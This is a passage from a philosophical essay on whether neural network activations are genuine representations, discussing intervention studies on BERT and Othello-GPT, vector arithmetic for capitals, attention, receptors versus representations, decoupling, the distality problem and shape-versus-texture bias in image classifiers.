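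Harding treats the whole set of patterns as the vehicle, because a single pattern carries information only in relation to the others the layer might have produced. Facchin would presumably reject the set as a vehicle.

Harding supposes that researchers have further trained BERT, a language model, to judge grammar, and that it wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT's activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. On Harding's account, the researcher can test this by altering the activations to mark "waltzes" as a noun and changing nothing else. If the suggestion is right, BERT's judgement should improve.

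It is difficult to remove one piece of information from a network without altering others. Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher removes the information that "man" is singular, and the difference in probability disappears. This may be because the model was using the information about number, or because the intervention also scrambled the information about which noun is the subject. Harding therefore requires probes for all other properties to give almost the same readings before and after the intervention.

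It is also hard to show that an intervention has removed the information, since nobody knows in detail how the later layers use it. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers, and counts the information as removed only if the intervention makes every successful and plausible probe less certain. For instance, the probability a probe gives to "singular" might fall from 95% to 50%, which raises its uncertainty from 0.29 bits to the maximum of 1 bit. Real experiments can only approximate this standard, because no one can try every plausible probe or check every other property. Some methods fall further short than others. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that iterative null space projection cannot distinguish the property researchers meant to test from one that is confounded with it.

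Two later papers drop the misrepresentation criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for identifying beliefs. It still seems worth keeping for structural similarity, because if correcting a pattern improves the output, that is direct evidence that success depends on the match between the pattern and its target.

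*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task. The same activations might represent grammatical number when a model fills gaps in text but not when it translates, so claims about what a model represents would be less general.

Even a network that passed all three tests might not be using a structural similarity. A lookup network with arbitrary codes for the three cities could carry information about them, use it and sometimes misrepresent them, even if the distances among its codes didn't match any relations among the cities. Harding intended the tests for information, so a claim about structure needs additional evidence about relations.

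### Othello-playing networks

The best-known interventions of this kind concern the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D6". The network had one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, and no information about the rules or how the squares are arranged. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When Li and colleagues left every game that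 began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to read the board from the activation patterns. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks themselves, misread 1.7% of the squares in the best layer, compared with about 26% in an untrained copy of the network. Linear probes misread at least 20%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had done badly because they were trained to identify each disc's colour, while black and white swap roles every turn. When linear probes were trained to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the view of the player about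 to move, they were up to 99.6% accurate.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered the activations in small steps until a probe indicated that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, taking as many predictions as there were legal moves. Half of their 2,000 test cases were positions that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method, which was to add the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation pattern in each layer. The error counts include both illegal moves among the predictions and legal moves missing from them:

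| Intervention | Average errors without it | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, reachable positions | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, unreachable positions | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, because it also takes the place of a legal move. An average of 0.12 errors per position therefore means about six wrong predictions per hundred positions. The results for unreachable positions are especially convincing, since the network could not have seen anything like them in training.

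These experiments also support success relevance. Predictions that suit the altered board are often wrong for the actual game, so the network performs worse when the encoded board doesn't match the real position. But Li and colleagues had to intervene in five layers in succession to produce this effect, because later layers could draw on information from earlier in the game that the intervention had not touched. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back.

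It is less clear that Othello-GPT uses a structural similarity. The interventions changed the encoded state of one square, so they did not test any relation between the codes for different squares. Such a relation may exist, since when Li and colleagues plotted the probe weights for all 64 squares, the plot looked somewhat like the board's grid, though even an untrained network gave a jumbled version of it. But they didn't alter this grid, and the network's predictions may not depend on it. In principle, an engineer could swap the directions that encode two squares, along with the weights that write and read them, and the network would predict the same moves even though the grid in that layer was now wrong.

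The network has to combine the right squares, since a move's legality depends on discs that lie in a straight line. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the encoded state of each square in turn and measured the effect on a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal mattered most. Othello-GPT therefore mirrors which squares are in line with each other, probably in the weights that combine the squares' codes rather than in distances among activation patterns. The connections between place cells mirror the closeness of places in the same way.

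Later work suggests that some networks encode the board without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could read the board even from a single-layer Othello-GPT. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), reviewing these experiments, reports that shallow versions make no causal use of the encoded board, while deeper versions use it in their middle layers. The shallow networks therefore meet Harding's information criterion but not the use criterion.

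Nanda and colleagues found a complication in the deeper network too. From about the thirtieth move, it often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one where a probe could read the whole board correctly, so it can't have worked out those moves from the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. But changing the encoded board in late positions also changed the predictions, with an average of only 0.112 errors, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

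Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama-2, on Othello. They looked for a mapping that aligns one model's activation patterns with another's, rather than using probes, which can pick up spurious correlations. In some cases they did this without indicating which patterns came from the same position, and reached up to 99% accuracy. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence that the models have learned the layout of the board. The result strengthens the case that the models share a structure, but it doesn't show whether any of them uses that structure to choose moves.

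*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for a world model without altering activations. It gives a trained model a small amount of data from a new task and examines how the model extrapolates. If a model predicts planetary orbits using Newtonian mechanics, a little data about forces should be enough to lead it to Newton's law of gravitation. Models trained on orbits predicted trajectories well but failed to apply Newtonian mechanics when adapted to new physics tasks. Models trained on Othello tended to extrapolate according to which moves were legal next, so they would tend to treat two positions with the same legal moves alike, even if the discs were different.

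This result is compatible with the interventions, which tested only the prediction of legal moves. A network can use information about the board for the task it was trained on but make little use of it when learning another. Harding's decision to tie representation to a task therefore looks more reasonable, despite the loss of generality. Someone who learned only that Othello-GPT "represents the board" might wrongly expect the network to use that information whenever it would help.

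### From countries to capitals

An experiment on capital cities comes closer to testing a relation between patterns. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, asked GPT2-Medium, a language model with 24 layers, for the capital of Poland after showing it one worked example. At each layer they converted the activation pattern into the word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. This word was "Poland" for several layers, then became "Warsaw" at layer 19.

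The change from "Poland" to "Warsaw" came from a vector that the layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token's pattern separately, had added to the model's running total. Merullo and colleagues tested whether the same vector would turn other countries into their capitals. They used prompts that gave no hint of capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free", which the model would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the output of the feed-forward blocks in the top six layers with the vector from the Polish example, the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

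They repeated this with other countries and territories. On average, the correct capital rose from about tenth place among the model's predictions to about third, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. The intervention had no real effect in about 37% of cases, which Merullo and colleagues think is because the model only weakly associated some rarely mentioned countries with their capitals. Occasionally the intervention produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Although the vector came from a question about a country, it also worked for American states, where it had no effect in only about 20% of cases.

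Williams regards the experiment as some evidence that language models are sensitive to relations between patterns, and speculates that the model might calculate the step from "France" to "Paris" in a worked example and then take the same step from "Poland". The difference between the two patterns would then affect later processing, unlike a difference in hue between two neurons. But the experiment shows only that the model adds a vector that has a similar effect on many countries. The model could have learned that vector in training, in which case it wouldn't need to compare any patterns when it answers.

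The vector could also work more simply, by raising the scores of all capitals. Suppose the pattern for China gives "China" a score of 10, "Beijing" 7 and "Warsaw" 1, because the model associates countries with their capitals. If the vector adds 5 to the score of every capital, "Beijing" comes first with 12, ahead of "China" with 10 and "Warsaw" with 6. The country's own pattern would determine which capital comes first. This would explain why the correct capital already ranked about tenth among some 50,000 tokens before the intervention.

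Under either explanation, the model relies on some structure, because a single change has to work for many countries. But that structure pairs countries with capitals, so it is not evidence either way on whether a model uses distances among activation patterns that mirror distances on a map.

The mechanism is also limited. Merullo and colleagues found it for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital or a verb and its past tense, but not for relations in which several items share an answer. When the prompt already stated that Warsaw was the capital of Poland, the model copied the answer without first producing "Poland" in its middle layers. The method had a weaker effect on capitals in GPT-J, a larger model, though GPT-J can respond to a vector of this general kind. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-J continued "If you ever travel to Italy, you have to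 visit" with Florence, but with Rome after a country-to-capital vector was added to its activations.

### Operations that compare patterns

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory holds that a relation between vehicles (here, activation patterns) can represent a relation between things only if the network has an operation that exploits the relation between the vehicles. Adding a fixed vector to one pattern at a time would probably not meet this condition. Attention in transformers is such an operation, because it lets the pattern for one token draw on the patterns for others.

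Each layer has several attention heads, and each head does the following for a pair of tokens:

1. It multiplies one token's pattern by a set of learned weights to produce a list of numbers called a query.
2. It multiplies the other token's pattern by a different set of weights to produce a key.
3. It multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the products. The result, called a dot product, determines how much the first token draws on the second.

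When a prompt mentions Lisbon, Porto and Madrid, the network therefore calculates relations among their patterns, and its next step depends on the results.

A simple recurrent network reads one token at a time and combines it with a single hidden state that summarises the earlier tokens. According to Mallory, such a network has no operation for computing relations between the vectors for different tokens, so it cannot use those relations. Its patterns may still have what Mallory calls an analogue structure, in which similar patterns stand for similar things. This is useful because a small disturbance to a pattern causes only a small error. But Mallory doesn't count it as structural representation unless some computation acts on the relations. Corey Maley rejects this distinction and argues that structural representation is analogue representation.

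Mallory may overstate the difference between the two kinds of network, because an ordinary weighted sum can also compare values. In the two-pixel layer, unit 1 subtracts the right pixel's brightness from the left's. Similarly, although recurrent networks have no built-in operation for comparing patterns, they could learn to store one city's position in their hidden state and subtract the next city's position from it.

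A network with attention may also not use the relation that researchers have measured. For the three cities on the road, the dot product of the patterns for Middle and West is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.07. For Middle and East it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.33. A head that used these patterns unchanged would link Middle more strongly to East, although West is closer both on the road and by straight-line distance in activation space. Learned weights can also make a head ignore one of the units or reverse its effect. The RSA score of 0.99 for these patterns could therefore describe a relation that no head responds to. To show that a transformer uses its similarity to a map, researchers would need to find out what its heads calculate and check whether that matches the geography.

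By Mallory's standard, the colour networks that O'Brien and Opie studied do not exploit their similarity to the colours, because they process one card at a time and never compare two patterns. Defenders of state-space semantics could appeal to Paßler and Doerig's weaker requirement that a structure should influence behaviour in a way that preserves the structure. A colour network might meet this requirement if similar patterns led to similar outputs.

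In a network made of weighted sums and simple thresholds like those in the two-pixel layer, a small enough change in a pattern can cause only a small change in the output. If that were enough for exploitation, almost any network would meet the third premise to some degree, so the premise would exclude very little. A more demanding test is to gradually change one pattern into another and check where the answer switches. This test makes sense only for tasks that involve comparing things, such as judging which of two cities is nearer, and not for tasks such as sorting cards into five colours.

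## Whether hidden layers represent or merely detect

Many thermostats control a furnace with a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms. The strip's positions have the same order as the temperatures, and the thermostat fails if the two stop matching. The strip therefore plausibly meets the argument's third premise, yet hardly anyone would say that it represents the room. The fourth premise adds that activation patterns must work as representations and not merely as detectors.

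### Hidden units as receptors

Ramsey calls a state that merely detects something a receptor. A thermostat's strip, for example, is a relay between the room and the furnace, since warmth bends the strip and the bent strip breaks a circuit. We can explain how this works without saying that the strip stands for anything. Ramsey thinks hidden units are also relays, which pass on a signal that the input sets off.

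Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021) gives a definition of detection that goes back to the philosopher Fred Dretske. A state V indicates T if T is more likely when V occurs than in general, or P(T|V) > P(T). Suppose 10% of the photographs shown to a network contain dogs, but 60% of those that strongly activate a certain hidden unit do. Strong activity in that unit then indicates dogs. On Dretske's theory, the unit also represents dogs if the system recruited it because it indicates them. Training plausibly recruits units this way, since it strengthens connections that help produce the right label.

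Facchin objects that ordinary devices meet both conditions. The position of a gun's firing pin indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include the pin for that reason. The less the pin's position corresponds to the trigger's, the less reliable the gun is, so the accuracy of this correspondence helps explain the gun's success. But it would be strange to conclude that guns contain representations of their triggers.

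The firing pin is a serious problem for anyone who counts a hidden unit as a representation because it is informative and the network uses it. Claims about a whole layer may seem safer, since a firing pin has no elaborate arrangement of states. In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) considers that Ramsey might reply that the relations cluster analysis finds among activation patterns are only latent in the network's dispositions. Morgan answers that we should judge a model by how it works. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, made of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like the sea but worked like the tides in certain respects. This is a good answer to Ramsey, but it applies to the thermostat as much as to the network, because the strip's possible positions are dispositions too.

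### The thermometer

Any good indicator with a range of states shares structure with what it indicates. This makes it hard to maintain, as defenders of structural representation do, that using a structural correspondence is what sets representations apart from detectors. Suppose a thermometer's column is 4 cm high at 10°C, 6 cm at 20°C and 8 cm at 30°C. Each height corresponds to one temperature, higher columns correspond to hotter temperatures, and differences in height are proportional to differences in temperature. The thermometer has this structural similarity simply because it is a good indicator. The same is true of a fuel gauge whose float sinks as the tank empties.

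Morgan concludes that there is no distinction between structural representations and receptors once both are properly defined. One of the most precise accounts of structural representation comes from the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who requires three things:

- The internal system must be homomorphic with the external one.
- Causal influence from the external system must maintain this match.
- The internal system must be able to guide behaviour towards the external one.

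If switching a furnace counts as behaviour, the thermostat's strip meets all three conditions. Morgan thinks that people see a difference between indicators and structural representations because they confuse structural representations with the mental models used in memory and imagination. Morgan holds that even plants have structural representations, so something more is needed to explain how people think about absent things. The philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro also argue that indicators are structural representations, and that the two have a "common fate".

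Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski replied to Morgan in 2017, and Facchin summarises their argument with a thermostat. Its strip might normally bend 1 mm at 10°C, 2 mm at 20°C and 3 mm at 30°C. With a strip that bent 3 mm, 1 mm and 2 mm at those temperatures, the thermostat could still work, provided each position triggered the right response. The order of the positions would make no difference, so the thermostat would not be exploiting the similarity between the positions and the temperatures.

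This reply works only if someone also rebuilds the switch. An ordinary thermostat set to 25°C might break the circuit whenever the strip bends more than 2.5 mm. With the scrambled strip, it would turn the furnace off at 10°C and leave it on at 30°C. Hidden units resemble the ordinary thermostat because the next layer multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, so a higher activation always pushes the next sum further in the same direction. Scrambling a unit's values would usually spoil the output unless the weights changed too. The order of states therefore matters in both devices, and we need another way to distinguish hidden layers from thermostats. Gładziejewski's remaining conditions, decouplability and error detection, are the obvious candidates.

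### Facchin's argument and its withdrawal

Facchin argued in 2021 that some receptors meet even these conditions. The argument runs as follows:

1. Receptors do not function as representations.
2. Every receptor is structurally similar to its target.
3. Every system that relies on a receptor exploits such a similarity.
4. Some receptors can guide behaviour while they are disconnected from their targets.
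5. Some systems can detect their receptors' errors.
6. In at least one system, receptors meet all of Gładziejewski's conditions together.
7. Meeting those conditions is therefore not enough to make something a representation.

Facchin supports the third step against Gładziejewski and Miłkowski by appealing to timing. Even if the order of the strip's positions doesn't matter, the strip must take up each position when the room is at the corresponding temperature. If the room goes from 10°C to 20°C to 30°C and the strip goes through the corresponding positions in a different sequence, the furnace will respond to the wrong temperature. This timing requirement applies to every indicator, including those with only two states.

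The examples of disconnected receptors come from simple robots. One robot had to track a moving target using a network that its designers had evolved by artificial selection. A touch sensor in this network fed its own noisy output back into itself, which set the robot spinning in search of the target when the two were not in contact. This is decoupling only in a weak sense, because nothing in the sensor's activity corresponded to where the target was. A driver planning a journey at a kitchen table, by contrast, can use the layout of a map to work out where places are.

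The robot in the sixth step had a small network for each of its senses and for its movements. Each network compared its current state with the state expected from the rest of the system, and the difference drove the motors. The robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze, although no causal chain connected the robot to the reward at the start of each trial. Its networks had no hidden units, so Facchin thinks few people would be tempted to say they contained representations.

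Facchin also imagines a smoke alarm in a building where fires leave heavy fumes near the floor, which a ceiling detector can't reach. An engineer adds a capacitor that charges while the fire burns and keeps the alarm ringing afterwards. Longer fires produce both more fumes and more stored charge, so the charge indicates the fumes without any contact with them. The engineer then adds a timer and a heat sensor, which correct false alarms by switching the alarm off if there is no heat. The capacitor now meets all four conditions, but it still functions only as a battery.

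Lee and Calder answered in 2023 that defenders of structural representation could respond in several ways. They could look for a fifth condition, though Lee and Calder do not propose one. They could specify the existing conditions more precisely, since a match in timing is much weaker than the match a rat would need to compare routes it has not yet taken. They could also treat the difference between detecting and representing as one of degree, or accept that the few receptors that meet all four conditions are representations. Most receptors do not meet them, so the word "representation" would not become trivial.

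The view that representing and detecting differ only in degree suits large networks, whose layers have vastly more states and relations than a metal strip. But more detail does not by itself change a state's function, just as finer markings on a thermometer do not change what it does. A more precise account of decouplability seems more promising, because it could require the state to supply information about the absent target. That requirement would exclude the spinning robot's sensor, though perhaps not the capacitor.

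Facchin has since withdrawn the argument, explaining in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* that Gładziejewski's conditions apply only to structural maps. A single height of a thermometer's column has no parts that mirror a temperature, so the 2021 argument showed only that indicators have a different kind of structural similarity.

This correction works for maps but not for hidden layers, since Facchin classes the hidden layers of simple classifiers as structural spaces, along with thermometers. One can even regard a whole network as a single, very complex indicator. Defenders of the fourth premise therefore have to find something activation patterns do that thermometer readings don't.

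### Absent targets and error signals in three kinds of network

Gładziejewski distinguishes weak from strong decoupling. In weak decoupling, no causal chain runs from the target to both the vehicle and the part of the system that uses it. In strong decoupling, the whole system has no causal contact with the target. Past contact must not count under these definitions, or even maps would not qualify as decoupled, since surveyors measured the roads to make them.

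The case for attributing either kind to an image classifier is weak. Its hidden layer produces a "dog" pattern when the classifier is given a photograph of a dog, and the next photograph replaces that pattern with another. Even if the dog died years ago, light from it produced the pixels that drive the layer. If a cloud sets off the same pattern, that is a false alarm, and the classifier isn't using the pattern to deal with an absent dog. To act on an absent target, the classifier would have to keep the pattern after the photograph had gone and use it for something, such as guiding a robot to where the dog was last seen. Some networks have this kind of memory. Morgan describes models of eye control in which a network's self-sustaining activity keeps track of where the eyes are pointing.

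The classifier has no error signal of its own either. Only the training program has access to the correct labels, and after training the network receives no signal when it mislabels a photograph. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, give the example of a network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old. They argue that it made no mistake "from its own perspective", because it had learned to respond to wrinkles and the wrinkles were there.

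Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya contrast this with a small circuit they simulated, which can correct its own errors. Seeing something white activates a unit for salt. If the circuit then receives the signal for tasting but not the one for a salty taste, an error unit becomes active and inhibits the salt unit. Other error units respond when something is present that should not be. In their view, a state represents salt only if the system can detect its own errors in this way.

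Error detection probably does not matter this much. As Facchin points out, adding a timer to the smoke alarm does not change how the capacitor works, so it is unclear why the timer should turn the capacitor into a representation. Similarly, a map can still be a map if no one is there to check it. The classifier's lack of decoupling is the stronger reason to call it a detector.

**A learned world model** is a network trained to predict how its surroundings will change, often in response to an action. Suppose such a network controls a delivery robot in an office. While the robot stands still with its camera off, the network predicts what the camera would show after the next step, then feeds each prediction back in as input for twenty steps. In one simulated route, the robot turns right and reaches a locked door, so the real robot chooses to go left. The door is around a corner and is not acting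 on the robot, but the network's activation pattern for the door affects the choice. If an experimenter replaced that pattern with the one for an open door, the robot should go right instead.

This is much closer to a driver planning with a map than to a thermostat, and it is the best case for the fourth premise. It also fits what Ramsey accepts as representation. Facchin thinks Ramsey was right to deny that simple classifiers simulate anything, but wrong to extend that denial to neural networks in general.

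The world can supply the error signal here without anyone providing a label, because the camera either shows the door or doesn't when the robot reaches the corner. But in ordinary training, an outside program still compares the picture with the prediction. The network can detect the error itself only if the difference affects what it does next, as in the robot that searched the maze. When the network runs without input, it can't detect any errors until the camera comes back on. If each step had a 2% chance of going wrong, all twenty steps would be right only about two times in three.

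A text generator is harder to classify because the answer depends on the target. If its pattern for Lisbon represents the word in the prompt, the target is present and drives the pattern, just as pixels drive a classifier. If the pattern represents the city, the target is nearly always absent. Absence alone is too easy a test, though, because a simple program that answered "Portugal" whenever someone typed "Lisbon" would also pass it. A better test is whether the model forms and uses a pattern for something the prompt does not name. For example, if asked which city a traveller would pass through between two others, the model might form a pattern for the third city before writing any name, and changing that pattern might change the rest of the planned route. The generator also takes each word it produces as further input, so it can continue for pages without new outside input, much as a world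 model does.

In training, the error signal is again available to the training program rather than to the network. In use, there is no correct next word to compare the model's output with. But the model's own text becomes its input, so it can respond to contradictions in that text, and current models often correct themselves this way. A model that writes and runs a program can also read the error message. These signals are available to the network itself, though they may not reveal which of its patterns was at fault. Similarly, Facchin notes that someone who keeps getting lost may have a bad map or be misreading a good one, so detecting a failure is not the same as detecting a misrepresentation.

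### Poldrack's case that hidden layers represent

Poldrack argues that even image classifiers meet Ramsey's job description for representations, but accepts that responding reliably to something is not enough to represent it. Beta cells in the pancreas respond to blood sugar with electrical activity much like that of neurons, but few philosophers would say that they represent it. Poldrack argues that image classifiers differ from beta cells because the structure of their layers matches that of the visual world, in which small parts make up larger ones.

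Poldrack argues from the number of possible images. His example is a greyscale photograph of a cat in a hat, with about 1.5 million pixels and 256 possible shades for each. The number of possible images of that size has some 3.7 million digits. A system that stored the right answer for every image would need an entry for each one, but the networks Poldrack discusses have only tens of millions of adjustable numbers. They can succeed only because natural images are a tiny, orderly fraction of the possible ones and their layers exploit that order. For example, a network can treat a slightly rotated photograph of the cat like the original. Poldrack concludes that we cannot make sense of how such a system works without describing its layers as representations.

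The calculation is a strong argument that a network is not a giant lookup table, but the network could still be an elaborate detector, suited to the world it operates in, rather than a representation of that world. Poldrack cites an experiment in which researchers used an image network to design pictures that made single neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire far more than any available natural image did. This is good evidence that the network and the monkey's brain respond to similar features, but both could be detecting those features without representing them.

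Poldrack also argues that networks can misrepresent. Changing a photograph of a panda in a way no person would notice can make a network label it a gibbon. Fodor's disjunction problem raises the possibility that the network's pattern means "gibbon, or panda altered in this way", in which case the network has made no error. Poldrack replies that we know the network was trained to minimise errors in classifying objects, and by that standard the label is plainly wrong. But that standard comes from the people who set the training goal. A firing pin that moves when nobody has pulled the trigger is also in error by the gunmaker's standard, and this doesn't make it a representation.

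The evidence for decoupling comes from brains. When researchers stimulated certain neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, the mouse behaved as if it saw something that was not there. Poldrack counts this as decoupling even though the experimenters caused the activity. Researchers did the equivalent in a network when they inserted activation patterns into Othello-GPT. But if outside interference is enough, a thermostat also shows decoupling, since anyone can turn off the furnace in a cold room by bending the thermostat's metal strip.

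To support the fourth premise for a particular layer, Poldrack's side would need to show that the network itself produces or keeps a pattern when its target is not driving the input, that it then uses the pattern to deal with that target, and that the match between the pattern and the target explains why the network succeeds. World models seem likely to provide such evidence, but it is much harder to see how a classifier that processes one photograph after another could.

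### Deep learning without representations

Some philosophers would describe all these networks without appealing to internal representations. In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) propose "computational phenomenology", which compares trained networks with first-person descriptions of experience. They draw on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought past experience settles into habits like sediment. On this reading, training gradually adjusts the weights, which all contribute to the network's response to each new input. It does not store symbols for external things.

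Engineers often use the activations from a late layer of one network as the input for another task. They call these activations representations, and the practice works. Beckmann and colleagues reply that its success shows only that the activations contain useful material. The activations are representations for the engineer who has chosen to use them, and nobody can perfectly reconstruct the original image from them.

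The distinction between what an engineer can use and what the network uses is important, because a successful probe alone does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Their point about reconstruction is weaker, because nobody can perfectly reconstruct a landscape from a map either, yet the map still represents it. They also argue mainly against something narrower than the fourth premise, namely symbols like those in a conventional computer program, each standing for one thing. Activation patterns could represent through their relations without being such symbols. Finally, they rely on the claim that researchers cannot break a network's processing down into interpretable steps. The Othello experiments have weakened that claim, since researchers could change one square of the encoded board and predict how the network's moves would change.

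Absent things are the hardest case for this approach. Beckmann and colleagues cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that "the best model of the world is the world itself", but a system can't use the world as its model when the relevant part is out of reach. They respond with the example of DeepDream, a technique that uses an image classifier to generate pictures. It starts from something like random noise and repeatedly alters it to increase the classifier's response to a chosen label. The weights used to recognise dogs can then produce dog-like images, although the network has no stored picture of a dog. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that human imagination similarly reactivates habits of perception, and call the result a "re-presentation".

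The delivery robot could also work like this, without a stored picture of the locked door. But those who hold that its network represents the door need only a pattern that guides the robot and helps it succeed because the pattern matches the door. Ramsey could still call a classifier's patterns relays, though to resist the fourth premise for the robot, a critic would have to explain, without appealing to that match, why the robot avoids the door. Alternatively, the critic could accept the match and explain why it makes the driver's map a representation but not the robot's pattern.

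## What makes a target distal and not just the input

The delivery robot's network predicts what the camera will show. Its activation pattern for the locked door could therefore represent the door or only the picture the camera would take of it, and the robot would turn left either way. The argument's fifth premise is that the target is the door.

Whether an activation pattern represents the dog or the pixels, or the door or its picture, is what philosophers call the distality problem. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) gives the example of a frog. Light from a passing fly excites a cell in the frog's retina, which makes the tongue dart towards the fly. Candidates for what the cell represents include the fly, the light and the image on the retina, as well as later events such as the tongue's movement and the meal.

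Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* separates this question from the question of which property of the object a state represents. People who agree that a toad's brain represents the worm in front of it can still disagree about whether it represents the worm as food or as something small, long and moving.

If a hidden-layer pattern represented whatever it correlated with most strongly, every hidden layer would represent its own input. An image network computes its hidden layer from the pixels by fixed sums, so the same pixels normally produce the same pattern. The pattern correlates less strongly with dogs, because a toy dog can produce nearly the same pixels as a real one. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, count this tendency to assign content at the wrong distance among the main difficulties for theories that rely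 on information alone.

### Similar shapes with different pixels

Structural similarity can help, but only where the structure of the objects differs from the structure of the input. Suppose a camera with nine pixels, in three rows of three, photographs cardboard shapes from above. A white plus on a black table makes five pixels bright (1) and four dark (0). A black plus on a white table reverses all nine. The camera also photographs a T in both colours. The distances from the white plus are:

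| Compared with the white plus | Pixels that differ | Distance between images | Same shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White T on black | 4 | 2 | No |
| Black T on white | 5 | 2.24 | No |
| Black plus on white | 9 | 3 | Yes |

If a hidden layer mirrors the pixels, its pattern for the white plus should be closest to its pattern for the white T and furthest from its pattern for the black plus. If it mirrors the shapes of the objects, its patterns for the two pluses should be close together, with both Ts further away. Ordinary photographs seldom separate these hypotheses so clearly. Two photographs of the same dog on the same lawn have similar pixels and show similar shapes, so a layer that puts them close together could be mirroring either.

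If the two pluses do come out close together, the layer isn't mirroring raw brightness, but it could still be mirroring their shared outline, which is also a feature of the image. To test whether it mirrors outlines or objects, we need to change the viewpoint. Seen from above, a mug and a plate both have round outlines, but from the side the mug's outline is roughly rectangular. A layer that mirrors outlines should put the top view of the mug near the top view of the plate, while a layer that mirrors solid shape should put it near the side view of the mug.

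No result of this kind can completely rule out the input as the target. Since the network computes its patterns from pixels, someone could define the "distance" between two images as the distance between the patterns they produce, and the hidden layer would mirror that relation perfectly. As in Newman's objection, the relation is contrived, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from something other than structure. Williams raises a related problem with less contrived rivals. A match with something in the world may be a by-product of a match with another structure that explains the system's behaviour more directly.

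### Texture against shape in image classifiers

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published the best-known attempt to test whether image classifiers respond to shape or texture. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small sets of weights across an image. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the test images, they used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to combine the shape of one thing with the texture of a second, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. A network's "shape bias" was the share of images it labelled by shape, out of those it labelled by either shape or texture.

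People mostly chose the shape, but *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that ResNet-50, a standard CNN, chose the texture on 70–80% of trials. Many researchers concluded that such networks recognise a cat more by its fur than by its shape. If so, a hidden layer could match the similarities among animals while responding to little more than patches of surface texture.

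That conclusion now looks too strong. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three flaws in the experiment. The "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline. It also covered the background, so it filled more of the image than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the texture from the background changes the networks' scores, which should not happen if the scores measured only how well a network represents shape.

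Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy survived. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping the main edges. The figures are percentages of each viewer's accuracy on the original photographs:

| Viewer | Shuffled 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled 6 × 6 grid | Smoothed texture |
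|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ViT (a transformer for images) | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP (trained on images with text) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Shuffling leaves most of the texture intact, yet the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle. A network that relied mainly on texture should have lost little. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied on local shape, such as the contour of an ear. The shuffle also creates artificial edges between the squares, which may account for some of the loss. The same ResNet-50 design did far better with modern training, so the weakness was not built into the design.

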